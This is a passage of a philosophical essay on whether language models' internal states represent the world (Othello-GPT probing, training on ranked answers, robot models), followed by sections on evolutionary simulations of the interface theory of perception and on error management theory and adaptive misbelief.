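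The researchers then trained a second program, a probe, to predict from the model's activations alone whether each square was black, white or blank. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

This doesn't yet show that Othello-GPT used any information about the board. Perhaps its activations only recorded the list of moves, and the probe learned the rules of Othello and computed the position from them. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations and see whether the predictions change. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found simple patterns in the activations for whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" meant belonging to the player about to move. When they changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. So the activations affected the predictions as information about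 the board should.

This makes the state a good candidate for having a function. A heart's thumping carries information about the heart but doesn't help pump blood. A probe could similarly find information that a network never uses, but editing the activations showed that the network used the information in this state.

But the experiments can't show whether the state represents the board or the list of moves. Given the rules, the list completely determines the position, so no game could distinguish a state that tracks the board from one that tracks a complicated property of the list. Selection can't favor one over the other, just as it can't favor detecting three-sided figures over detecting three-angled ones. *Board* is the more useful description for a researcher who wants to know what editing the state will do, which is a reason to prefer it, but that reason doesn't come from the model's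 history.

Researchers have compared the arrangement of larger models' inner states with the arrangement of things in the world. Patel and Pavlick, for example, gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the numerical codes computers use for those colours. GPT-3 then produced good codes for other colour words, which suggests that its states for colour words are arranged much as the colours are. They ran similar tests with directions in a grid made of text characters, and GPT-3 still did well when they rotated the grid.

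The rotation also shows that the relations among the compass points don't determine which state stands for north, because turning all the points by 90 degrees leaves those relations the same. Landau and Keren make the general point that a similar structure doesn't explain why a state has one content and not another. They also report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and the properties researchers look for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that others had reported between models disappeared. A probe's success on a very large model is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless someone also shows that the model uses what the probe found.

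### Training that depends on facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on the training that follows pre-training. To turn a text predictor into a chatbot, developers usually have people rank its answers by standards that include truthfulness. They train a second model to predict the rankings and adjust the chatbot's weights so that this model scores its answers highly. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that if a state persists through this training because it helps the chatbot give true answers about uranium, its function is to carry information about uranium.

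The chatbot needn't be accurate for this to work, since a false answer may be a misrepresentation because the state was supposed to track the facts. They think whether an answer is helpful also depends on the world. A cake recipe, however fluent, is helpful only if the cake turns out well.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that the problem remains unsolved. One reason for doubt is that raters can reward only what they *think* is true. If a rater believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, training rewards the answer "Sydney". A critic can therefore argue that the function of the chatbot's states is to track what raters believe, and that any connection with Australia belongs to the raters.

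This is the Canberra case again with raters in place of writers, but the critic's conclusion is too strong. Where raters check answers against an atlas, their approval depends on Australia, and a state that tracks Australia helps to win it. The history then includes both the raters' approval and the facts, as the frog's included both the look of the fly and its food value. It seems to support a range of contents, and a theory that selects one of them needs a further rule. (How far training on approval makes chatbots truthful in practice is a separate question.)

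Giving a language model a body or a camera doesn't by itself give its states new functions. In SayCan, a language model broke down requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot to carry out. Nobody retrained the model according to whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's contact with apples didn't give the model's states new functions. Later systems such as RT-2 use a single model trained to turn images and instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that this training plausibly gives the model's states functions tied to success in the physical world. But RT-2 learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, and its weights didn't change when its own grasps failed. A state that tracks the apple helps RT-2 match the recorded movements, so the state's connection with apples is still indirect, much like a chatbot's connection with uranium. A robot that learned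 from its own failed grasps would have a history more like the frog's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's weakest case is learning from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did with the colour codes. The weights don't change, and whatever the model picks up is gone when the conversation ends. They point to research suggesting that processing a prompt can itself work like gradient descent, but it is hard to see how a state that lasts for one prompt could exist because of its past effects.

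### Doubts about meaning and use

*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* presents a different objection. The same words can mean different things on different occasions, so their meaning depends on what the speaker intends, and language models have no intentions. When a person says "I'll meet you at the bank", for instance, their intention settles whether "bank" refers to a riverbank or a building.

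This is a stronger objection to the claim that a chatbot's sentences mean something than to the claim that its inner states do. If a model has different activations for the two kinds of bank, and these lead to different continuations, its states distinguish the two without anyone intending it. Nobody thinks a frog intends its brain state to represent a fly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also deny that having such states amounts to understanding language. But they claim that the outputs have meaning, so they need to explain how a sentence can get its meaning without a speaker who means it.

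In a blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière summarise their theory as requiring that states were selected for carrying information that guides successful behaviour. Wojciech Kryszak objected in a comment that this would apply to an ordinary industrial controller, since engineers also choose its settings because they work. A teleosemanticist can agree that a controller's state represents, for example, a temperature, as the magnetic bacteria weren't much more sophisticated. The post also raises the possibility that a model's contents don't match human concepts. Othello-GPT is a small example. Its simplest code for discs was "mine" and "yours", whereas people usually call them "black" and "white".

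Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, questions whether teleosemantics can explain how anything first comes to have representations. Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose thought. But on a teleosemantic theory, a state gets content only if another part of the system uses it to guide behaviour in the right way. Wu argues that a system organised like this already uses states as representations, so the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Wu doesn't say that teleosemantics is wrong about which content a state has once a system is organised this way.

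The argument seems to fail for simple cases. A mutation in an ancestor of frogs might have connected a cell that responded to small moving things with a muscle that shot out the tongue. The first snaps would have needed only that physical connection. If they caught insects and the animal left more offspring as a result, the cell's response would have had a function in later generations. Selection could therefore begin without anything already using a state *as a representation*.

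Wu has a more demanding kind of representation in mind, however. It requires that a system's use of a state be sensitive to what the state is about, and that the system's own organisation register when the state is wrong. A history of selection doesn't guarantee either, and nor do the Othello experiments. Editing the board state changed the predicted moves, but that doesn't show that Othello-GPT could register an error about the board. The training program measured errors in predicting moves, but it wasn't part of the finished model. Swampman, who looks surprised when he finds buttons in the tin, does better by this standard than both Othello-GPT and a frog that keeps snapping at pellets.

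## Simulated foragers and whether selection favours accurate perception

On Papineau's theory, a state such as the vervets' eagle call can have content even if it is not usually right, so teleosemantics leaves open whether natural selection tends to make perception accurate. Many vision scientists have assumed that it does. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, quote a textbook that calls visual perception "useful only if it is reasonably accurate". They tested the assumption by letting different ways of perceiving compete in simple games.

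Donald Hoffman has built a general theory on such games, the interface theory of perception. He compares perception to a computer desktop. An icon helps someone open a letter, but nothing inside the machine has the icon's shape or colour, and a screen that showed the circuits' activity would be useless for writing letters. He thinks our senses likewise guide action by hiding what the world is like.

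In this debate, perception is "veridical" if it preserves the structure of the world. Suppose an animal sees amounts of food as colours. Its perception is veridical if one can rank the colours so that anything in a higher colour contains more food than anything in a lower one. An animal with only two colours can meet this condition, so veridical perception need not be detailed. An interface strategy instead sorts things by their payoff, and need not preserve their order by amount of food.

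### Three territories and two colours

In the simplest game, two agents each take one of three territories. A territory holds between 1 and 100 units of food, with every amount equally likely, and the food an agent gets determines how well it reproduces. "Truth" agents see the exact amounts and take the best territory available. "Simple" agents see a territory as green if its food exceeds a certain boundary and as red otherwise. They take a green territory if there is one, and choose at random between territories of the same colour.

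The best boundary for a simple agent is 100/√3, or about 58. Its expected food when it chooses first is then:

Chance that all three territories are red: 0.58³ ≈ 0.1951  
Average food in a red territory: (1 + 58)/2 = 29.5  
Average food in a green territory: (59 + 100)/2 = 79.5  
Expected food: 0.1951 × 29.5 + 0.8049 × 79.5 ≈ 69.7

A truth agent that chose first would get 75.5 on average, so exact sight adds less than 6 units here. But when the two types meet, the simple agent always chooses first, because seeing more takes more time. The truth agent has to pick from the two remaining territories and gets only 55.1 on average, about 20 units less than if it had chosen first.

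Which type will spread depends on how each does against both types of opponent. The first two rows of the table use Mark and colleagues' rule, under which a coin toss decides who goes first only when both agents are the same type. The last two rows show what would happen if a coin toss always decided who went first.

| Agent | Expected food against a simple agent | Expected food against a truth agent |
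|---|---|---|
| Simple, always ahead of truth | 59.1 | 69.7 |
| Truth, always behind simple | 55.1 | 63.0 |
| Simple, with a coin toss | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Truth, with a coin toss | 65.3 | 63.0 |

Under the original rule, simple agents do better against either opponent, so they take over and the truth agents die out. When a coin toss replaces this rule, the truth agents take over. They see equally well under both rules, so they die out under the original one because of the time they spend looking, not because of their accuracy.

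Energy use can have the same effect. Mark and colleagues deduct energy for every bit of information an agent uses. Telling 100 amounts apart takes about 6.6 bits, so a truth agent uses about 20 bits on three territories, while a simple agent uses 3. Even with a coin toss, truth agents would lose their advantage if each bit used up more than about 0.35 units of food.

These penalties are realistic. Neurons can save time by working in parallel, as Mark and colleagues point out, but every extra neuron uses energy. We should therefore expect animals to see only as much detail as they can use. In a version with two resources, using more than about ten evenly spaced boundaries to divide the scale brought no further benefit, even when information carried no penalty.

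The simple agents' perception is veridical, because a green territory always has more food than a red one, so none of this favours false perception. Payoffs do affect which real differences the agents notice, because they affect where the best boundaries between colours lie. Agents with several colours do best if most of the boundaries are near the top of the scale, because they are usually choosing between good territories and rarely need to tell one poor territory from another.

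### When more is not better

So far, more food has always been better. But as Hoffman often stresses, many things are good only in moderation. Too little water or salt kills an animal, and so does too much.

Mark and colleagues modelled this with a bell-shaped payoff that is highest at 50 units. Truth agents now competed with two types that see only three colours. Order-preserving agents see small amounts as red, medium amounts as yellow and large amounts as green, and they prefer yellow. Interface agents see amounts near 50 as green, amounts somewhat above or below that as yellow, and very small or very large amounts as red, so they can't tell a territory that contains almost nothing from one that contains far too much.

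When information was free, the expected payoffs against an interface opponent were:

Truth: 64.46  
Interface: 61.77  
Order-preserving: 59.05

The ranking was the same against the other opponents, so truth agents took over. They lost to the interface agents once getting information used up more than about 4.3% of their expected payoff. This threshold was lower in richer environments, at 2.8% with 30 territories and 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory.

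Interface agents beat order-preserving agents by 2.72 units because they don't have to preserve order. The costs can't explain the gap, because both types have three colours and the same costs for them. So veridical perception does lose here, but only because colours are scarce. An agent with a hundred colours could preserve the order and also know which amounts were best, whereas an agent with three wastes one if it uses different colours for 5 and 95, which are both worthless.

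Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, reconstructs Hoffman's argument with a model in which the loss looks much larger. Agents choose among three bananas, whose colour runs from 0 (green) through yellow to 1 (black). Their nutritional value peaks at 0.5 and falls off on both sides, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Each agent has four signals for the colours. The best order-preserving strategy has an expected utility of 0.4791, while the best strategy overall, which is an interface strategy, has 0.6747. (If bananas simply got better as they got darker, the best strategy overall would preserve order.)

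Much of this gap comes from a rule about choosing. The agents always take the banana with the highest-ranked signal, so an order-preserving agent will choose a black banana over a slightly green one. Mark and colleagues' order-preserving agents were free to prefer the middle colour. Suppose we give Martínez's agents that freedom but only three signals, with the middle one covering colours from 0.32 to 0.68. The chance that at least one of three bananas is in that range is 1 − 0.64³, or about 0.74. Bananas in the range have an average utility of about 0.80, and the others about 0.13. The agent therefore expects:

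0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.13 ≈ 0.63

About three quarters of the gap has disappeared, although the agent's perception still preserves order. Most of the original loss came from restrictions on the agent's preferences rather than from its perception.

### The Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem

Simulations cover only the cases that somebody has thought to simulate. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, offers a general theorem instead. It starts from the fact that different states of the world, some more probable than others, can produce the same percept. It then compares two ways of choosing between percepts.

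An agent using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most likely produced each percept, then chooses the percept whose most likely state has the highest payoff. An agent using the "Fitness-only" strategy considers all the states that could have produced each percept and chooses the percept with the highest expected payoff.

For example, suppose an animal can visit a bush that looks like A or a bush that looks like B. Bushes that look like A have ripe fruit with probability 0.4, unripe fruit with probability 0.3 and rotten fruit with probability 0.3. Ripe fruit is worth 5 and the rest is worth nothing. Bushes that look like B always have berries worth 4. The likeliest state behind A is ripe fruit, so the Truth strategy compares 5 with 4 and picks A. But the expected payoffs are:

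A: 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 2  
B: 4

The Fitness-only strategy picks B and gets twice as much.

In Prakash and colleagues' own example, a forager using the Truth strategy makes the opposite mistake, choosing a percept worth 5 over one worth 6.6 on average. The better percept has a one-in-five chance of coming from an excellent food worth 20, but the forager ignores this chance because a poorer food is more likely.

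By definition, no way of choosing can have a higher expected payoff than one that maximises expected payoff. What remains to be shown is how often the Truth strategy does worse. The theorem concerns all possible payoff functions and all possible prior probabilities for the states. If there are *n* different percepts, it says that the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

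(n − 3)/(n − 1)

This is 1/2 for 5 percepts, 0.8 for 11 and 0.98 for 101.

The bound covers how often Fitness-only wins, but not how much it gains by winning. It is also a doubtful guide to real animals, because the proof treats every pair of percepts that the two strategies might prefer as equally likely. Both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, so they will often prefer the same percept. For example, if everything that looks ripe is at least fairly good to eat, it makes little difference whether an animal considers the most likely state or the average.

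A more basic objection is that the theorem defines "truth" unfairly. Prakash and colleagues define it as picking the most probable scene, because vision scientists often describe perception as a search for that scene and because picking it gives the best chance of being exactly right. They acknowledge that other rules are possible, such as averaging over the scenes. But an agent that keeps only the most likely scene discards most of what it knows. The Fitness-only agent avoids bush A because it correctly judges that such bushes have ripe fruit only 40% of the time. It needs accurate probabilities to calculate which choice is best for its fitness, just as the hopeful patient needed the real 20% to work out the value of hope.

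So the theorem compares acting on a single guess with acting on all of one's information. People who think it will probably stay dry may still take an umbrella, and we would not say they had given up truth for usefulness.

The theorem also assumes that both agents have the same senses, so bushes that look like A to one look like A to the other. The agents differ only in how they rank what they see. The theorem therefore can't show that selection favours senses that scramble the order of things, which was the conclusion drawn from the earlier games.

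Prakash and colleagues wouldn't accept that perception should use more accurate probabilities, because they think it is a mistake to treat perception as inference about the objective world at all. They take the theorem to support this view. But someone who does treat perception as inference can accept the whole proof and reply that the brain should keep track of several possibilities, not just the most likely one.

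### Whether an interface percept is false

Males of an Australian jewel beetle try to mate with a certain kind of beer bottle, whose shiny brown glass resembles a female's wing cases. Hoffman uses the beetle to show that a species can rely on tricks that work only in the environment where it evolved. As with the frog and the pellet, it is harder to say whether the beetle misperceives the bottle, because its percept is wrong if it means *female* but right if it means *shiny brown surface*.

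Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, argues that Hoffman and his co-authors misunderstand what it means for perception to be veridical. We have to know what a percept represents before we can say whether it is accurate. If evolution has tuned an animal's percepts to payoffs, they may represent payoffs, and if so they may well be accurate. Cohen concludes that the interface theory is committed to veridical representation and isn't an alternative to it.

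Hoffman and his co-authors reply in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* that their proofs don't assume that percepts represent anything. They add that an error-correcting code can detect changes to a message in transit without anyone knowing what the message means. For example, a sender might add a 0 or a 1 to each binary message so that the number of ones is always even. If a message arrives with an odd number of ones, it has been changed.

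The reply is right that one can ask whether a percept preserves structure without asking what it is about, but a percept that doesn't preserve structure isn't necessarily false. For example, a car's warning light might come on when the tyre pressure is either too low or too high. The light doesn't preserve the order of the pressures, but the pressure is wrong when it comes on, so it misrepresents nothing in the sense that mattered for the frog. The interface agents' red is like this light, since it always goes with a low payoff.

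Hoffman can still say that such percepts reveal very little about the world apart from its payoffs. Cohen's objection doesn't refute this important claim, but the claim is about how informative the percepts are, not whether they are true.

### One way of seeing and many things to do

The warning light is good enough for a driver who only wants to know whether to stop at a garage, but it doesn't show the person at the garage whether to add air or let it out.

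Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) built an argument on this sort of case in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*. Nearly all earlier work had given agents a single task. In 2012, Hoffman and a co-author had acknowledged that animals have several tasks, but they saw no reason in principle why this should make perception veridical, and left the question open.

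Berke and colleagues imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools and finds its best food, fly larvae, in fresh ones. Number the pools from 1 to 11 by how salty they are. Suppose the payoffs for laying eggs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, which is an example they give, and that the payoffs for feeding fall evenly from 20 in pool 1 to 0 in pool 11. An interface frog sees pools 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red. A veridical frog sees pools 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. The average payoffs for each colour are then:

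| | Laying eggs | Feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Interface frog | Green 17.6, red 4 | Green 10, red 10 |
| Veridical frog | Green 11, red 9.2 | Green 5, red 16 |

The interface frog's colours are excellent for choosing where to lay eggs but useless for finding food. The veridical frog can find food much better, but it can learn very little from its colours about where to lay eggs. No frog can do both well with only two colours. But the more varied an animal's tasks are, the less it gains by fitting its colours to any one of them.

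To test this, Berke and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 agents. A resource came in 11 quantities, and every agent had a fixed map that made each quantity look either red or green. The maps started out random. Each generation, an agent played 100 rounds. In each round it faced between 2 and 11 of the quantities, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff for its current task, and took something of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs tended to have more offspring, who inherited their parent's map, except that each of its 11 colours had a 0.001 chance of switching.

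The tasks differed only in their payoffs. Every payoff function had a single peak in the middle. Berke and colleagues left out functions that only rise or only fall, because these would have made it too easy for veridical perception to succeed. They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations for each, and after 1,500 generations checked whether the most common map preserved order.

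| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical map was commonest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | Most |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Even the 8% figure overstates how well accurate perception does with a single task. The payoff in those simulations was usually higher at one end of the scale, so a map that sorted by payoff happened to preserve order too.

Selection can favour veridical perception when an animal has only two tasks, if their payoffs are different enough. Hundreds of tasks may seem necessary because Berke and colleagues chose the payoff functions at random, so many of them were alike. In further simulations, they used two tasks and varied how much the payoffs overlapped. Veridical maps dominated in only 10% of simulations when the overlap was almost complete, in 91% when it was about a half, and in all of them when it was about a tenth.

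The result depends on the agents' maps being fixed. An agent that could change its colours to suit its task could use one interface for laying eggs and another for feeding. Berke and colleagues argue that human vision doesn't change to suit the task in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for instance, one of two equal lines looks longer, even to people who have just measured both. Some experiments seemed to show that a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper, but the effect vanished when researchers gave people another explanation for why they were wearing one. Berke and colleagues grant that this view of perception is controversial and say only that, if it is correct, it poses a problem for the interface theory.

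They also limit the argument in other ways. An animal that perceived more dimensions than it had tasks could reserve one dimension for each task, so it might keep an interface for all of them. And an animal with very few goals might do well with an interface anyway. They suggest the dung beetle as a possible example. (MuZero, a game-playing program whose model of its world only has to predict what affects reward, is a similar case among machines.)

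This is the best evidence that selection can favour perception that preserves order, but the agents' perception is still very crude. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of the final agents had maps that simply split the scale into two nearly equal halves. Those agents could tell large quantities from small ones and nothing more. Berke and colleagues conclude that humans probably perceive "the world as it is", which goes well beyond what the simulations show. (Whether selection favours true *beliefs* is a further question, because people may gain from overrating themselves even if their eyes are accurate.)

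### Smell, bark and a changing world

Martínez reaches a similar conclusion with a model based on bark beetles, some of which choose trees by both their smell and the colour of their bark. In the model, a beetle on dark trees does best with a scent of about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a beetle on light trees does best with a scent of about 0.8. The two kinds of tree are equally common, and the beetle can see which kind it is on. The expected utilities are:

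Interface strategy tuned to one kind of tree: 0.3952  
Interface strategy tuned to both kinds at once: 0.4382  
Order-preserving strategy: 0.6610

The order-preserving beetle chooses the weakest scent on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. This flexibility is itself an advantage, since the interface beetles rank their signals the same way whatever the bark. But there is a good reason for a flexible beetle to have order-preserving signals. The same scent can be good on one tree and bad on another, so a signal that just meant *good* would have to depend on the bark, which the beetle can't smell. A signal for the scent's strength lets the beetle combine it with what it sees. Martínez found that the order-preserving strategy wins once the two peaks are about one standard deviation apart.

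This supports Papineau's reply about Pietroski's kimus. If an animal uses the same percept for several purposes, the percept needs to track something that matters to all of them, which is more likely to be a feature of the world than a payoff.

The purposes can also change over time. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, a later reply to Hoffman, Angelucci et al. suggest that in a changing environment, information that seems useless can increase fitness, up to a point, even when an agent with that information uses no more bits than an agent without it. This might happen with the frog. If its eggs came to need saltier water, an interface frog's green pools would no longer be the best ones, and some of its red pools would be. A frog with several colours in the right order could keep the same colours and change which one it preferred.

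Prakash and colleagues claim that their theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. This is correct for an agent that can recalculate its expected payoffs whenever the payoffs change. But the agent needs to know how probable the different states of the world are to do this, so an agent that recorded only which percepts had led to high payoffs in the past could not recalculate.

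### How payoffs are arranged

Hoffman and his co-authors argue more generally that perception tuned to payoffs won't reflect the structure of the world. Hardly any of the ways to assign payoffs to things preserve their order. For example, 11 quantities can be matched with 11 different payoffs in 39,916,800 ways, and the payoffs steadily rise or steadily fall in only two of them. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* they argue that counting every possibility equally is the only unbiased method, and that anyone who prefers another must explain why the logic of natural selection requires it.

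Chemistry and physics, rather than the logic of selection, offer an explanation. In most of those 39,916,800 arrangements the payoffs jump about, so that a frog's eggs might thrive at one level of salt, die at a slightly higher level and thrive again at the next. Real eggs aren't like that, because nearly equal amounts of salt have nearly equal effects. Berke and colleagues make this assumption explicitly. They point out that if an animal had many tasks whose payoffs all jumped about, perceiving the quantity would be no use to it, and no map would do better than any other. Hoffman is right that payoffs often rise and then fall, but payoffs that follow this pattern are still orderly.

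His boldest claim is that even space and time may belong only to our interface. These simulations cannot address it, because each starts with a world that contains a quantity with a real order, then tests whether agents perceive that order. The games also assume that there are territories and foragers to choose between them. If these too are only icons, it is unclear what the games are about, or why their results should be evidence of how our own perception evolved.

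## Smoke alarms, overconfidence and errors that pay

Even an animal that perceives its surroundings accurately has to act on uncertain evidence, and some mistakes do much more harm than others. A smoke alarm that goes off when somebody burns the toast is a nuisance, but people can die if it stays silent during a fire, so it makes sense to build alarms so sensitive that most of their warnings are false. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse called this the smoke detector principle and applied it to the body's defences, such as coughing and anxiety, which often start when there is no threat.

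To work out how sensitive an alarm should be, let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Someone who acts on the alarm has an expected loss of (1 − p)F, because the effort is wasted if there is no danger. Someone who ignores it has an expected loss of pM. It is better to act when

pM > (1 − p)F

which is the same as

p > F/(F + M)

If missing a fire does 99 times as much harm as reacting to a false alarm, people should act whenever the chance of fire is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose an alarm goes off 1,000 times, with a 2% chance of fire each time, and reacting to a false alarm does one unit of harm. Reacting every time does about 980 units of harm. Ignoring every alarm means missing about 20 fires, which does about 1,980 units. So people should react every time, even though about 98% of the alarms are false. For the same reason, vervet monkeys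 may do well to look up at every eagle call, even if aeroplanes cause most of the calls.

### Snakes and sticks

In 2000, Martie Haselton and David Buss extended this reasoning to human psychology and called the result error management theory. According to the theory, if one kind of error regularly harmed our ancestors' reproduction more than another, natural selection will have biased us towards the less harmful one. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) use the theory to explain many human biases, including fear of harmless spiders, superstition and excessive optimism.

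In one of their examples, a walker sees something long and thin in the grass. Sticks are nine times as common as snakes. Stepping away from a stick wastes 1 unit of fitness, but letting a snake come close may cost 50. The walker should treat the thing as a snake if

P(evidence | snake)/P(evidence | stick) > (0.9 × 1)/(0.1 × 50) = 0.18

The walker should therefore step back even if a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to look like this. Sticks are also nine times as common, so the chance of a snake is then only 1 in 51, which is the threshold that the smoke alarm rule gives when a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

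Haselton and Nettle count the walker as biased whenever the right-hand side differs from 1. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that a threshold of 1 is unbiased only if snakes and sticks are equally common to begin with. If sticks were nine times as common and a snake were no worse than a wasted step, the formula would give a threshold of 9, which Haselton and Nettle would call a bias against detecting snakes. But evidence that just meets this threshold makes a snake as likely as a stick, so the walker is going by whichever is more probable.

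Some evidence for the theory comes from courtship. Haselton and Nettle argue that ancestral men lost more by missing a chance to mate than by courting a woman who wasn't interested, so men should tend to overestimate women's sexual interest. In an experiment Antonia Abbey published in 1982, men and women who had never met talked in pairs while hidden observers of both sexes watched. The male observers saw more sexual interest in the women than the female observers did. Later studies with photographs, videos and written stories found similar differences.

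In Haselton and Buss's studies, men and women agreed closely about which dating behaviours showed more interest than others, with correlations above 0.90. The men differed only in putting the overall level of interest higher.

The observers had nothing to gain or lose by their ratings, so these results seem to concern what people believe and not only how they act. McKay and Efferson accept that the studies suggest a real bias in belief, but they add that men and women might start the experiment with different expectations because they grew up with different experiences. Each person's expectations would then be reasonable given what that person had seen, and the ratings might converge if men and women watched the same people for long enough. Haselton and Buss had considered a similar explanation and offered evidence against it.

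### Sounds that come closer

Haselton and Nettle also apply the theory to hearing. It is usually better to prepare too early for an approaching object than too late. In a 1990 study described in *Judging time-to-passage of looming sounds*, people watched a vehicle approach until it disappeared from view, then pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. They pressed it too soon, by 20% to 40% of the actual time. People who only heard the vehicle also tended to press too soon.

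Other results are less clear. *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds* found that this was true of sounds close to the listener. But except at the slowest speed, listeners generally underestimated how fast the sounds were moving, so even an approaching sound could seem slower than it was.

In *No error on the side of safety*, Merz, Förster and colleagues (2026) tested the theory more directly. They played tones that grew louder or quieter by 15 decibels, as if something were approaching or moving away. A quarter of a second later, they played a second tone, and listeners judged whether it was as loud as the end of the first. If hearing exaggerates approaching sounds for safety's sake, listeners should often accept a slightly louder second tone as a match.

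Merz and colleagues scored the answers from −1 to 1, with positive scores for misjudging the final loudness in the direction the tone had been changing. In the first experiment, with 30 students, the average score was −0.27 for rising tones and −0.29 for falling ones. In the second, with 32 students, they also played steady tones so that they could subtract people's general errors in judging loudness. The corrected scores were 0.01 for the rising, "approaching" tones, which people judged almost perfectly, and −0.41 for the falling, "receding" ones, which they heard as louder than they were.

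This counts against the claim that we hear approaching things as closer than they are. But it doesn't explain away the early button presses, because loudness through headphones is only one cue to distance and the students didn't have to estimate when anything would arrive. Merz and colleagues suggest that people expect sounds to change at a certain speed, and that this expectation distorts receding sounds more because people pay less attention to them. They haven't yet tested that part of their explanation.

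### An accurate belief and a cautious policy

Even if everyone jumped out of the way too early, they wouldn't necessarily have false beliefs. McKay and Efferson illustrate this with the actor George Clooney in a singles bar. Suppose he would regret a missed opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman with at least a 1% chance of being interested. He knows that exactly 2% are interested, so he approaches every woman there, and 98% turn him down. His beliefs are accurate, though an observer might think he greatly overrates his charms.

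The walker, too, can step back from the stick while thinking it is probably a stick. Haselton and Nettle obscure this possibility by defining the adoption of a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", so that a walker who steps back counts as believing there is a snake.

One way to tell the difference is to look at what else the walker would do. She would refuse an even bet that the thing was a snake, because she doesn't think it likely. Ramsey's chicken is a harder case, because if all it ever does is avoid the caterpillars, there may be no fact about whether it wrongly believes that each one is poisonous or rightly treats each one as a risk.

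Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, measured how much unequal error costs affect people's choices. In an experiment with 670 subjects, people guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue, knowing that it would be red one time in three. Each person also got a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In one version, a right guess won 3 Swiss francs and a wrong guess lost 3. In the other, the stakes rose to 6 francs when the state was red, so missing red cost twice as much as missing blue.

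After a red clue, the probability of red is

(1/3 × 0.6)/(1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.43

With equal stakes, a person should guess red only if its probability is above 0.5, so blue is still the best guess after a red clue. With unequal stakes the threshold falls to 1/3, and red becomes the best guess. After a blue clue the probability of red is 0.25, so blue is best in both versions. Somebody with accurate beliefs and no other information would therefore never guess red in the first version but would guess it after every red clue in the second. In the experiment, doubling the penalty for one error raised the share of red guesses from 16.9% to 58.8%. People didn't follow the rule perfectly, but they could have changed their guesses this much without believing anything false about the state.

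Efferson and colleagues also tried to trigger a bias that people may have evolved, a readiness to suspect that somebody is behind events. According to error management theory, people should have this bias because ancestors who missed a hidden enemy suffered more than those who imagined one. Some participants read that when the state was red, "we will reward you" or "we will punish you", while others read that their income would rise or fall. This wording had no detectable effect on participants' guesses. A few words on a screen may be too weak to trigger such a bias, so the result is only slight evidence against it.

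It is hard to design an experiment that separates belief from policy. In 2009, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people predict whether they would find fruit or some other resource at the next place they looked. People tended to expect streaks, although the results were random. Both kinds of correct guess paid the same, so this looks like a false belief. But McKay and Efferson note that every way of guessing a coin toss does equally well, so someone who knew the results were random could also have guessed in streaks. They propose telling people in advance that there will be exactly 50 successes and 50 failures. After two successes, the chance of another is 48/98, so anyone who still bets on a streak makes a mistake that costs money.

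### When accurate beliefs are not available

McKay and Efferson think a false belief can be best for an animal if something prevents the animal from having an accurate one. Suppose a stone will hit a man in three seconds and he wants to move with a second to spare. He can correctly estimate three seconds and move after two, or wrongly estimate two seconds and move then. Both keep him safe, but the accurate estimate would also help him catch the stone. If his brain only let him move when he expected the stone to arrive, the false estimate would be better.

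Error management theory therefore needs to explain what the limit is. One suggestion is that the nerve cells needed for accurate estimates would use too much energy, which is also why some of the simulated foragers did better with only two colours. Johnson et al. (2013) also tried to explain why humans would have needed evolved biases to behave adaptively. Such limits are plausible, but a list of cautious behaviours doesn't show that they exist. *Cortical signatures of auditory looming bias show cue-specific adaptation* reports that several kinds of animal freeze and flee at approaching sounds, but these responses would be sensible with or without a mistaken estimate.

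### McKay and Dennett's test

So far we have considered only the effects beliefs have through the actions they lead to. A belief might also do good just because somebody holds it. The hopeful patient sleeps better because of the hope, and no way of acting on the true chance of recovery would have the same effect.

McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), ask whether natural selection has ever favoured false beliefs for their own sake. They first set aside those caused by a malfunction in the mind, such as many delusions. A mind that works properly also forms false beliefs, often because its information is incomplete. For example, a traveller who gets wrong directions from a stranger will believe them. Such errors are side effects of a system that works well enough overall, and natural selection didn't favour the errors themselves.

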